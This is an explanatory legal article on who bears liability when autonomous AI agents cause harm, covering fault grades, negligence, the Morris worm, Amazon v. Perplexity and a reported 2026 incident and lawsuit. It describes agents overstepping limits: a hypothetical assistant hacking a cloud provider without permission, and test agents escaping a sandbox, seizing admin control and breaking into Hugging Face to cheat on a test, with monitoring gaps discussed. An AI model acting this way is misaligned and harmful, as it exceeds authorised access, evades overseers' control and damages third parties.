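# Liability for harm done by autonomous AI systems pursuing goals that researchers or users gave them

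## Who sets an AI agent's goal, and how the law grades fault

The law on liability for harm done by autonomous AI systems determines who must pay compensation or face punishment when software working without step-by-step human direction injures someone, damages their property or costs them money. It draws on criminal law, regulation and above all tort law, the civil rules that require one person to compensate another for a wrong even if they have no contract. The subject became urgent in 2025 and 2026, as companies began selling AI agents to the public. An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal from a person and then takes a series of actions towards it with little or no further human direction. It can send email, spend money, run code and sign in to websites, and some of those actions affect people who never agreed to deal with it.

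A review of the case law in the Solicitors Journal, a British legal magazine, found no decision directly on harm done by autonomous AI systems, so lawyers reason from rules that courts made for ships, employees, machines and defective goods. Several bodies are working out how far those rules apply. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, scholars and practitioners, began a project on the question in October 2024, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. In Singapore, a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, convened more than 20 members of the legal community and published their views in May 2026 as *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, followed in July with *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden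 and colleagues, which covers harm that nobody set out to cause. Neither document binds a court. The British drafters and most of the Singapore group think that contract and negligence law can deal with most cases, and both groups had the most trouble with agents that behave in ways nobody predicted.

### What goes into a goal

Most current agents consist of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, connected to ordinary software that lets it search the web, change a database or run a program. A chatbot's answer has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent can act directly, which removes a human decision for which a court could otherwise hold someone responsible.

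For questions of liability, an agent's goal has to cover more than its task, which is all the word means in everyday speech. Suppose a florist installs an agent program on the shop's computer and gives it two tools, the shop's mailbox and payment card. The florist then writes standing instructions, which tell an agent what it is for and how to behave across all its tasks, and sets a limit of $500 a day. The program comes with a safeguard, a window that asks a person to confirm each purchase, but the florist finds it annoying and switches it off. Finally, the florist types the task, which is to watch the wholesalers' prices and buy roses for Saturday when they are cheapest. If the agent causes harm, a court may well care more that the florist connected the card and switched off the safeguard than about how the task was worded.

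The florist is both a deployer, the person who sets up an agent and puts it to work, and a user, the person who gives it a task. The company that trained the underlying model is the developer. If the florist tries two sets of instructions on real suppliers to learn which gets lower prices, and publishes the result, the florist also becomes a researcher. A large AI company can hold all these roles at once when it trains a model, builds an agent on it and tests the agent in its own laboratory. IMDA's group also listed parties in between, such as firms that supply tools or assemble finished agents, and treated all its categories as archetypes without sharp boundaries. The labels can still matter legally, since the European Union's AI Act would count the florist, who runs a business, as a "deployer" but excludes people who use an AI system for purely personal purposes.

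A party's control over an agent is a better guide to whether it set the goal than the party's label. A florist who uses an agent knows the shop but cannot alter the model, whose general behavior was shaped by a developer who cannot see the shop. "Goal-setter" is a useful term for whoever chose the agent's task, limits, tools, standing instructions and safeguards, and one agent may have several.

### Why the agent cannot be the defendant

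Only legal persons, which include human beings, companies and some other bodies, can owe a duty, answer a lawsuit or pay damages. An AI agent is not a legal person, and it owns nothing it could pay with. Software also falls outside the criminal law definitions of "person" and "act" in the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute wrote and many US states have borrowed from. The Code defines a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association, and an "act" as a bodily movement.

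Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 expressly denied AI systems legal personhood, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), which criticises such laws as premature and too categorical. An Ohio bill would bar AI systems from owning property or bearing liability, according to Strohacker's summary in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025).

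*How to Count AIs* (2026) makes a serious argument for the opposite approach, which is to house agents in limited-liability companies. It argues that making a human pay for a harm nobody could practicably have prevented deters nothing. Existing company law would still hold the owners liable in many cases where they could have prevented the harm. Even under this scheme, the defendant would be a company that people set up and funded, and a victim would benefit only if that company held enough money or insurance.

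For now, courts assess fault by looking at the people behind the software. The nearest precedent is *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore case in which a technical fault led trading programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. To decide what one side "knew" about the mistake, the majority examined the programmer's state of mind when the program was written. That approach suits a program that follows fixed rules much better than an agent, which can take a step that no programmer or user contemplated. IMDA's group also saw a danger that people in control of an agent could escape liability simply because they did not foresee what it did.

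### The grades of fault

Fault has to lie with a person, so it depends largely on what that person meant, knew or overlooked. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's system and slows it down for other users. Suppose the florist's agent does this to a wholesaler's website. The same slowdown can fall under any of five grades of fault. The first four tests below follow the *Model Penal Code*.

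| Grade | What must be true of the person | The florist |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Causing the result is their conscious object | Sends the agent to knock the site offline before a rival can order |
| Knowledge | They are aware that the result is practically certain | Wants only prices, but the same settings crashed the site twice last week |
| Recklessness | They consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Has read a warning that the agent can flood small sites, and leaves it on overnight |
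| Negligence | They should be aware of such a risk, and are not | Never checks how often the agent looks up a price |
| Strict liability | Nothing: neither state of mind nor care matters | Capped the rate and tested the cap, which then failed |

Criminal law mainly requires the higher grades of fault. Where a criminal statute does not specify a state of mind, the Code sets recklessness as the minimum, so a florist who was only negligent would have committed no crime. A legislature can expressly lower the minimum to negligence, though criminal negligence still requires a gross departure from reasonable care. It can also require no fault at all, which the Code accepts for minor violations and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended that.

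An ordinary lapse in care is enough for a civil claim, whether or not the person noticed the risk. A stranger therefore usually sues for negligence, and strict liability applies only in particular fields, such as defective products. Higher grades of fault still matter in civil cases because they can lead to punitive damages in many US states.

Regulators, by contrast, can act on the breach of a duty set in advance, before anyone is harmed. The Solicitors Journal notes that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching their obligations under the AI Act.

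### The steps of a negligence claim

If the wholesaler lost a day of orders and sues the florist in negligence, it must show that the florist owed it a duty of care. In the United States this is often easy. Zipursky (2009) explains in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause* that the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, sets out a strong presumption that everyone must take reasonable care not to cause physical harm. But much of the damage that agents do is to money or data, where that presumption helps less. Singapore's courts also look for proximity, a sufficiently close and direct relationship between the parties. IMDA's group doubted whether a company that supplies an agent has such a relationship with every stranger whose server the agent might reach, since that would come close to a duty owed to the whole world.

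The next element is breach, which means that the florist took less care than a reasonable person would have. The Singapore group based the care expected of each party on what that party controlled. A developer might have to train the model to follow instructions, build in guards against illegal acts and disclose any unwanted tendencies found in testing. The firm that assembles the agent might have to test it again and give users a way to intervene. For an agent sold to the general public, the group suggested measuring the buyer against a "reasonable non-technical user", and it questioned whether such a user must watch the agent all the time, since people buy agents so that they don't have to. A business that deploys an agent has less excuse. *AI Tort Liability* (MacKenzie, 2025), in which a retired judge argues that existing negligence law is adequate, lists choosing a system unfit for the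 task and failing to provide human oversight among a deployer's possible failings.

The wholesaler must then prove causation, normally by showing that the loss would not have happened but for the florist's carelessness. The evidence can be poor when an AI agent is involved. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, but that text is not a reliable record of what produced the action. An outsider may also have planted instructions on a web page that the agent read. The Harvard lecturer Jordi Weinstock told Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, that when a single task passes through thousands of subordinate agents, no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. English law partly addresses the difficulty of proving causation. Where several careless parties each contributed to one harm and none of them was necessary or sufficient for it, a court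 may accept proof that a party "materially contributed" to the damage. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the UK taskforce sees no reason in principle why that rule should not apply to AI cases.

Claims over harm done by AI agents are most likely to fail on foreseeability. A defendant must have been able to foresee a risk of the type of harm that occurred, but the law does not generally require that anyone could have foreseen how it came about. IMDA gives the example of a company whose trading agent steals from other people's accounts. The company may never have imagined theft, but it could certainly have foreseen that a trading agent might lose people money, and financial loss is the type of harm that occurred.

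The *Restatement* states the limit slightly differently, making a defendant liable only for harm that results from the risks that made the conduct careless. In its standard example, a father hands a child a loaded gun and the child drops it on somebody's foot. The father was careless because the gun might fire, so he is not liable for the injured foot, which an unloaded gun would have hurt just as much. By the same reasoning, a florist who carelessly set no spending limit for an AI agent would not be liable on that ground if the agent leaked customers' addresses.

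*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that the foreseeability requirement makes negligence hard to apply to users of agents, but grants that this will change as the dangers become common knowledge. The objection is stronger for a private user than for a developer who has test results, and the rule about the manner of harm already weakens it considerably. The last element is loss, for which the wholesaler must prove how much the outage cost.

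### How much care is enough

The best-known test of breach comes from a sunken barge. In January 1944 a line of barges broke loose in New York harbour after two men had carelessly retied the ropes. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker whose propeller holed her, and she went down with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to see that she was leaking: her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke loose and later invented a story to excuse it. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was at fault for leaving her unattended, and wrote the answer as algebra. If *P* is the probability of the accident, *L* the loss it would cause and *B* the burden of adequate precautions, failing to take them is negligent when

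$$B < P \times L.$$

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the useful version of the formula, which Whitney sets out for students in *Economics 357*, takes *P* as the change in probability that the precaution brings. Suppose that a laboratory could spend $20,000 on cutting a test computer off from the internet, and that this would lower the chance of an agent escaping and causing a $100 million loss from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The expected loss would fall from $100,000 to $10,000. Because that $90,000 reduction exceeds the $20,000 cost, leaving the precaution out is negligent. With the same probabilities, leaving it out would not be negligent if the possible loss were below about $22 million.

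As Zipursky points out, the *Restatement* refers to the *foreseeable* likelihood and *foreseeable* severity of harm, so fault depends on what a reasonable person could have estimated beforehand. For a new kind of agent, there may be no reliable estimate of *P*. The goal-setter can still be at fault, because reasonable care sometimes includes finding out. A developer that could have measured the failure rate for a few thousand dollars will have a weak defense if it says it did not know the rate. Juries weigh the three quantities roughly, without assigning numbers, but the inequality is still a good description of what they weigh.

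### Sharing the bill

*Carroll Towing* also shows how courts divide a loss. One of the two men who retied the ropes was a harbormaster employed by the Grace Line, which had chartered the tug, and the court held the company liable for his carelessness. This is vicarious liability, in which one person, typically an employer, is liable for a wrong committed by another, typically an employee, without being personally at fault. On the UK taskforce's reading, it does not extend to AI agents, although they also work on somebody's behalf. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that vicarious liability requires another legal person who committed the wrong, and an AI system is not a legal person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses an agent. Some duties, such as a hospital's towards its patients, also stay with whoever owes them even if AI does the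 work.

The *Anna C*'s owner was also partly to blame, for leaving no one aboard the barge, so the court split the damage from the sinking equally among the owner, the Grace Line and the tug company. Dividing damages by each party's share of the blame is called comparative fault, and MacKenzie expects it to apply in the same way to developers, deployers and users. Comparative fault also reduces what a careless victim can recover, which English lawyers call contributory negligence. The UK taskforce gives the example of a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it leads through serious hazards that another road would avoid.

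When several parties share the fault for a loss, the victim may not recover all of it if one of them cannot pay. Suppose the wholesaler lost $300,000 and a court puts half the fault on the florist, 30 per cent on the firm that built the agent and 20 per cent on the model's developer. If each owes only its own share and the florist is bankrupt, the wholesaler is $150,000 short. Under joint and several liability, the wholesaler may collect the whole sum from any one of them, such as the developer, which must then pursue the others for their shares. The Grace Line was in the developer's position in 1947. It owed the barge's owner the full damage from the collision and could recover the tug company's half only so far as a limited fund allowed. US states differ on when the rule applies. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill written for the campaign group Future of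 Life Institute, would authorise it for every company in the chain behind an AI product. That would favour victims and give the richest company in the chain a reason to care how the others behave.

### When the goal is innocent and the means are not

These rules all assume that somebody's fault can be found and graded. IMDA's group tested that assumption with a hypothetical case in which a user, Alice, tells her assistant agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. She has given it access to an online document with her card details, set a payment limit and told it to ask her before any sensitive or high-impact step. At midnight the cloud company that stores the document is down for maintenance. The agent breaks into the company's servers to get the card details, which prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' files, and thieves use some of the data. In its written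 reasoning, the agent noted that it should consult Alice about this step, that she was asleep and that the class might fill up.

Alice intended the booking, but she did not intend or know about the break-in and had tried to prevent anything like it. She therefore did not cause it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and the case that she was negligent looks weak. The company that sold her the agent had warned in its terms that it might take unexpected actions and that users remained responsible. Those terms bind Alice at most, because the cloud company never agreed to them. Whether the seller or the model's developer was negligent depends on what their tests had shown about agents that work around obstacles. The group accepted that the break-in might have happened even if everyone in the chain had taken reasonable care.

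*Acting with AI* (2026) belongs to a line of work that tries to fill this gap with existing concepts. It starts from the rules on people who act together, under which someone who shares a common design, or substantially assists another's wrong, is also responsible for it. From these rules it draws attention to control, authorization, reliance, foreseeability and how far the agent strayed from its assignment. By those measures, Alice chose the goal but withheld permission for the means. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) takes a stricter view of goal-setters in general. It compares them to parents, who can be responsible for a child's particular harmful act without having intended it, if they knew or should have known of the weakness that led to it.

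The disagreement is about how broadly to describe what happened. Hardly anyone would have foreseen that an agent would hack a cloud company at midnight over a class booking, but it is easier to foresee that an agent that meets an obstacle may get round it by means its user never allowed. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the UK taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is highly likely to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", so liability depends largely on how broadly "kind" is read. The broadly described behaviour has been harder to call unforeseeable since July 2026, when OpenAI's test agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test. The same question arises on a smaller scale with an assistant that cancelled a stranger's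 gym booking.

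## The Morris worm of 1988 and computer-crime law

Long before AI agents existed, US courts had to deal with a program that did more than its author wanted. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year computer science graduate student at Cornell University, found several security holes in the software that connected the early internet. To demonstrate them, he wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. The worm had no instructions to delete anything, and according to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), Morris wanted it to spread widely, use little computing time and escape notice.

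The worm was much simpler than an AI agent because it followed fixed rules. But Morris, like the user of an agent, started it and then did not choose which machines it entered. It got in by exploiting flaws in a mail program and in "finger", a program for looking up other users, by moving between computers that accepted each other's users without a password, and by guessing passwords.

Morris had foreseen that several copies of the worm on the same machine would slow it down and eventually crash it, so the worm checked each computer for an existing copy before installing itself. Other programmers could have defeated the worm by making their computers falsely report a copy, so Morris had it install itself anyway every seventh time it received a "yes". He expected the surplus to stay small, because shutting a computer down killed the worm and most computers were shut down every week or two.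 But he badly underestimated how often the worm would reach the same machine again. A computer that it reached 14 times between shutdowns would collect about two surplus copies, while one that it reached 1,400 times would collect about 200.

Morris released the worm on 2 November 1988 from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to hide its connection with Cornell. Machines around the country soon crashed or froze. Morris and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. The usual estimate is that the worm reached about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time, though that figure began as a guess. The worm cost universities, military sites and medical research centres between $200 and more than $53,000 each. A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and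 Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and the trial court sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

### Intent to enter, without intent to damage

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act then punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby causes damage or keeps authorised users out, resulting in losses of $1,000 or more. Morris argued on appeal that "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as to the access. The Second Circuit disagreed and upheld the conviction.

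The judges relied on the history of the provision to decide that "intentionally" applied only to access, not to damage. The 1984 version had used "knowingly" twice, once for the access and once for the damage. When Congress rewrote it in 1986, it changed the word to "intentionally" and put it only before "accesses". The Senate committee's reason for the stricter word also concerned access: it wanted to spare people whose unauthorised access was "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless". The judges did not accept the prosecution's simplest argument, that a comma in the sentence separated "intentionally" from the words about damage.

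This is a reasonable inference from the drafting, but there was evidence against it. The same Senate report described the new offence as aimed at people who intentionally damage data, and a House committee called it a "malicious damage" felony. The court dismissed such remarks as isolated. The *Model Penal Code* would also have favoured Morris, because it normally applies a state of mind that an offence mentions once to every element of that offence. But such a rule is mainly meant to protect people who have no reason to think they are doing anything wrong. Morris was already a trespasser before any computer crashed, because he had deliberately sent a program into other people's machines.

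The ruling is harsh on a researcher who means no harm. Morris's wish to expose weak security was no defence, and neither were his efforts to limit the load the worm put on computers. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he was careless in misjudging how fast it would copy itself.

Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his permission, since he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and any user of the network could send mail to other machines. The court answered that he had used holes in the mail program and "finger" to get into other machines, rather than using the programs to send mail or look people up. The same reasoning would cover an AI agent that has legitimate access to one system and exploits a flaw in it to reach another. It would show that the access was unauthorised, but not whether any person intended it.

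### How the Act grades damage today

Congress rewrote the Act's damage offence in the 1990s, and the offence now has three levels. They apply to any "protected computer", which in practice means almost any machine connected to the internet.

| What the person did | State of mind about the damage | Usual maximum for a first offence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly sent a program, code or command | Intended it | 10 years |
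| Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | Was reckless about it | 5 years |
| Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | None required, but damage and loss must result | 1 year |

The two longer prison sentences also require one of the serious consequences listed in the Act, such as losses of at least $5,000 in a year or damage to ten computers. The third level keeps the rule in *Morris* but makes the crime a misdemeanour rather than a felony.

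Today Morris's case would turn on whether he was reckless. He knew that surplus copies of his worm could crash a machine, because he had designed a check to prevent them, and he then weakened the check to make the worm harder to stop. A jury could well find that he consciously took an unjustified risk. He would answer that he believed a rate of one in seven was safe, which would make him careless at most. Testing the worm on a few isolated machines would have taken little effort and shown him how fast it really multiplied, so negligence in a civil court would have been easier to prove than recklessness.

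Victims can also sue under the Act, but not for the negligent design of software. A victim whose only complaint is that a developer trained a model badly has to rely on ordinary tort law.

### Whether an unasked break-in is intentional

The two lower levels both require intentional access. Someone who tells an agent to break in clearly meets that requirement, because the law has long held people responsible for crimes they commit through another. The case is harder for someone like Alice, whose assistant agent broke into a cloud company to fetch her card details while she slept. After the breach of Hugging Face, prosecutors could also ask whether a developer intended the access.

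The Act's wording favours the defendant. Congress wanted to reach people with "a clear intent to enter" someone else's files, and Alice did not know that her agent would enter anything except her own document. Recklessness about access is not enough, because the Act considers recklessness only in relation to damage. A developer who knows that its agent sometimes breaks into other systems and still connects it to the internet has consciously risked unauthorised access, but the Act has no offence of reckless access. Under the rule of lenity, courts also resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

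Morris's case gives prosecutors their best argument. He had never heard of most of the computers that the worm entered, and the court did not require proof that he had any particular one in mind. It was enough that he wanted the worm to enter computers he had no permission to access. A user who has seen an agent break into systems and then tells it to obtain a file whatever it takes arguably has the same general purpose.

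The argument becomes stronger when someone runs an agent many times. Suppose a laboratory knows from testing that one run in 200 leads to a break-in, and then runs the agent 1,000 times with internet access. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one break-in is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{1000} \approx 0.993.$$

Any single run will probably be harmless, but at least one run is practically certain to cause a break-in, and the *Model Penal Code* treats awareness of that certainty as knowledge. The defence would reply that Congress deliberately replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally". But Congress said it made the change to protect people who access a file by accident, and the laboratory does not fit that description well. A court could convict or acquit on those facts. Convicting over a single break-in that nobody expected would stretch the statute too far.

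Someone who later learns that an agent is inside another company's system and leaves it running has chosen that access from then on. In civil law, a person who accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act while knowing the facts can also become bound by it, which is called ratification. Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* describes how that doctrine might extend to AI agents, but notes that US courts have not definitively ruled on whether a company is legally responsible for an agent that exceeds its set limits.

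### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first federal appeals court to apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to an AI agent did so in a case about access that users had requested. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose optional Assistant can shop for customers. Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025 under the Act and a similar Californian statute.

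On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, in the federal district court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order for a claimant who seems likely to win at trial. Customers had let Perplexity's Assistant into their password-protected Amazon accounts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought the customers' permission did not matter, because Perplexity lacked Amazon's authorisation. On that view, a user cannot give an agent permission on the site's behalf. Chesney called it a close question, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order before it took effect.

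The law professor Orin Kerr has long favoured a position in between. Kerr (2026), in *AI Agents and the CFAA*, argues that someone who borrows a login shares the account holder's permission if and only if they are acting as that person's agent. He compares the borrower to an employee given a house key to feed the owner's pets. If courts applied this test to software, a shopping agent would share the customer's permission while doing the customer's shopping, but not if it used the login for something else.

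The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on 4 August 2026, reasoning that the customer, rather than Perplexity or the Assistant, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The Comet browser runs on the customer's own machine and fetches Amazon's pages. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers therefore never contacted Amazon's, and the judges did not think that receiving screenshots and sending instructions amounted to access. The Assistant could not have gained access either, because the Act punishes "whoever" does so and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". The judges added that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity gain access, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*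 (2026).

The court's reasoning on the California claim is less convincing. The California statute also covers a person who causes access, and a company whose servers direct the browser's steps through a store arguably causes it. The court accepted that the state law was broader, but held that the relevant person was still the customer.

The decision is also narrow. By its own terms, it applies only to access under the Act and to the facts before the court, and it does not cover tort claims. Ropes & Gray warn that the result might differ for an agent that contacts a website directly from its developer's servers. This matters for research because a laboratory that tests an agent on its own computers cannot argue that a customer's browser made the connection, and would have to argue about intent instead.

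Perplexity also argued that any intent to enter the customer's account belonged to the customer, who directed the Assistant. That argument works when a customer sends an agent shopping, but when an agent breaks in without direction, it leaves nobody with the intent that the Act requires. One of the judges, John Hinderaker, raised this problem at the June hearing by asking whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia. The court went on to call the agent a tool, so a user could in future have "accessed" a computer through an agent without intending to.

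The ruling has both benefits and risks for a user who directed the agent. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026), asks whether Amazon could now bring its claims against Perplexity's users, since the users are the ones who gained access. The court did not decide that question, but noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

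On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers do, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The August ruling rested on a description of what those servers do, so the question of access may reopen if Amazon can prove that description wrong.

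Such contract claims have worked before. LinkedIn failed to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to stop the data company hiQ Labs from copying public profiles, but a court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the dispute ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban. Amazon can try the same approach because its customers have accepted its conditions of use. When an agent enters a company's systems uninvited, however, the company will often have no contract with anyone involved and would have to sue in tort.

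## OpenAI's test agents, Hugging Face and California's lawsuit

The best-documented case of AI agents entering another company's systems without permission happened in July 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing its models' hacking skills in its own laboratory when hundreds of agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were looking for the answers to the test. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack an outside company. California sued OpenAI over the incident that November.

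OpenAI trained the models, chose the task, set up the test environment and decided which safeguards to use, so it was the developer, deployer and researcher. This removes most of the usual argument about which company in a chain should be liable for the harm. The remaining question is how much care a laboratory owes to strangers when it tests something dangerous.

### The choices behind the test

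Each of the 898 tasks in the test, ExploitGym, requires a model to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI uses such tests to learn what a model can do before deciding which safeguards to release it with. A model that refuses to hack would look harmless whatever its abilities, so OpenAI switched off the filters that stop its public models from helping with attacks. It also left out the standing instructions and automatic reviews that constrain its customers' agents. In its first statement on the incident, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described leaving these protections off as intentional.

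OpenAI's choice of model and tasks added to the risk, because an agent that rarely gives up and cannot solve its task is likely to look for a way round it. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the hacking, and OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in one of the training runs behind this model increasingly probed the limits of their surroundings, and the training reinforced the habit. The company then gave the model a test that included 198 tasks none of its models had solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93 per cent came from those 198.

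OpenAI's hardest choice to defend was not using its monitoring software on these tests. The software reads a model's written reasoning and raises an alarm at signs of misconduct, and OpenAI already used it on many of its advanced training runs and most of its internal coding agents. It would not have distorted the measurement, because it only reads and reports. There were also many signs of misconduct to detect. One agent wrote that it was attacking a third party, "potentially outside intended scope", while others called the hacking unethical and refused to join in. OpenAI later concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

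### What staff knew, and when

In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI gave the following dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken administrator control of a shared internal system, and take it offline |
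| 7 July | Security tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises another alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and blocks the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

A court would probably look hardest at the decision to resume testing on 7 July. On 27 June, staff could still think the strange activity was confined to the laboratory. By 5 July, they had proof that agents in the same test had seized a system shared with other research work. Staff withdrew the agents' login details, closed the gaps they knew of and warned the maker of the affected software. But two days later the tests were running again without the reasoning monitors, and within about a day agents were back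 on the internet.

The leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages to one another, although another team had seen some of this activity in late May. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its shorter post it wrote that they "should have". The second wording would be more useful to a claimant because it comes closer to admitting fault.

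California and OpenAI give different accounts of how OpenAI learned that it had lost control. The state alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, it learned this only when Hugging Face informed it. According to the technical report, an OpenAI alert on 19 July started the investigation, and OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face, which had already made the break-in public. In both accounts, OpenAI noticed nothing until days after the intrusion had ended.

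About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Those counts come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its review was independent but short, with three people working at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The newspaper says the attack lasted six days, while California says it lasted two and a half. Both may be right, since agents reached the internet on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July.

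The damage was modest for an attack on that scale. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and OpenAI reported that they had also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

### The unfair competition claim

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation in September. On 30 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a binding demand for information (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit appears to be the first by a US state over the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which cites the BBC. It relies on an unfair competition law and a public nuisance law (California Attorney General's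 Office, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

California's Unfair Competition Law protects the public as well as competitors. It forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and the state can win by proving any one of these.

A practice is "fraudulent" under this law if it is likely to deceive the public. The state need not show that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer relied on its statements. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, and that it broke its own internal policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) identifies one of those policies as the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published safety policy. The state alleges that OpenAI never put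 in place the continuous monitoring the Framework called for. This allegation is probably the best-supported part of the case, because OpenAI has admitted that its reasoning monitors did not cover these tests, so the argument will be about what exactly it had promised.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). How damaging the gap is depends on what counts as losing control, because not disclosing many trivial incidents would mislead people much less than not disclosing a few serious ones. OpenAI said in late July that it had found nothing else as serious as the attack on Hugging Face, which could be true even if there were many other incidents.

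California's appeal courts disagree about what makes a practice "unfair" to consumers. One common test weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness. On the harm side, Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment because it put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI can answer that developers learn from such tests which safeguards a model needs. That would justify running the tests but not explain why nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning. The "unlawful" branch covers violations of other laws, so if the state proves a public nuisance, the same facts can support this claim too.

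The state wants a court order to stop the alleged practices, the return of any money OpenAI improperly obtained, the surrender of profits from the violations, and civil penalties. The law caps the penalty at $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how the court counts. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the most that each defendant could owe is

$$80 \times \$2{,}500 = \$200{,}000,$$

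which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. Courts can count misleading statements instead. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each communication. OpenAI's public assurances could therefore cost it far more than the break-in itself.

### The public nuisance claim

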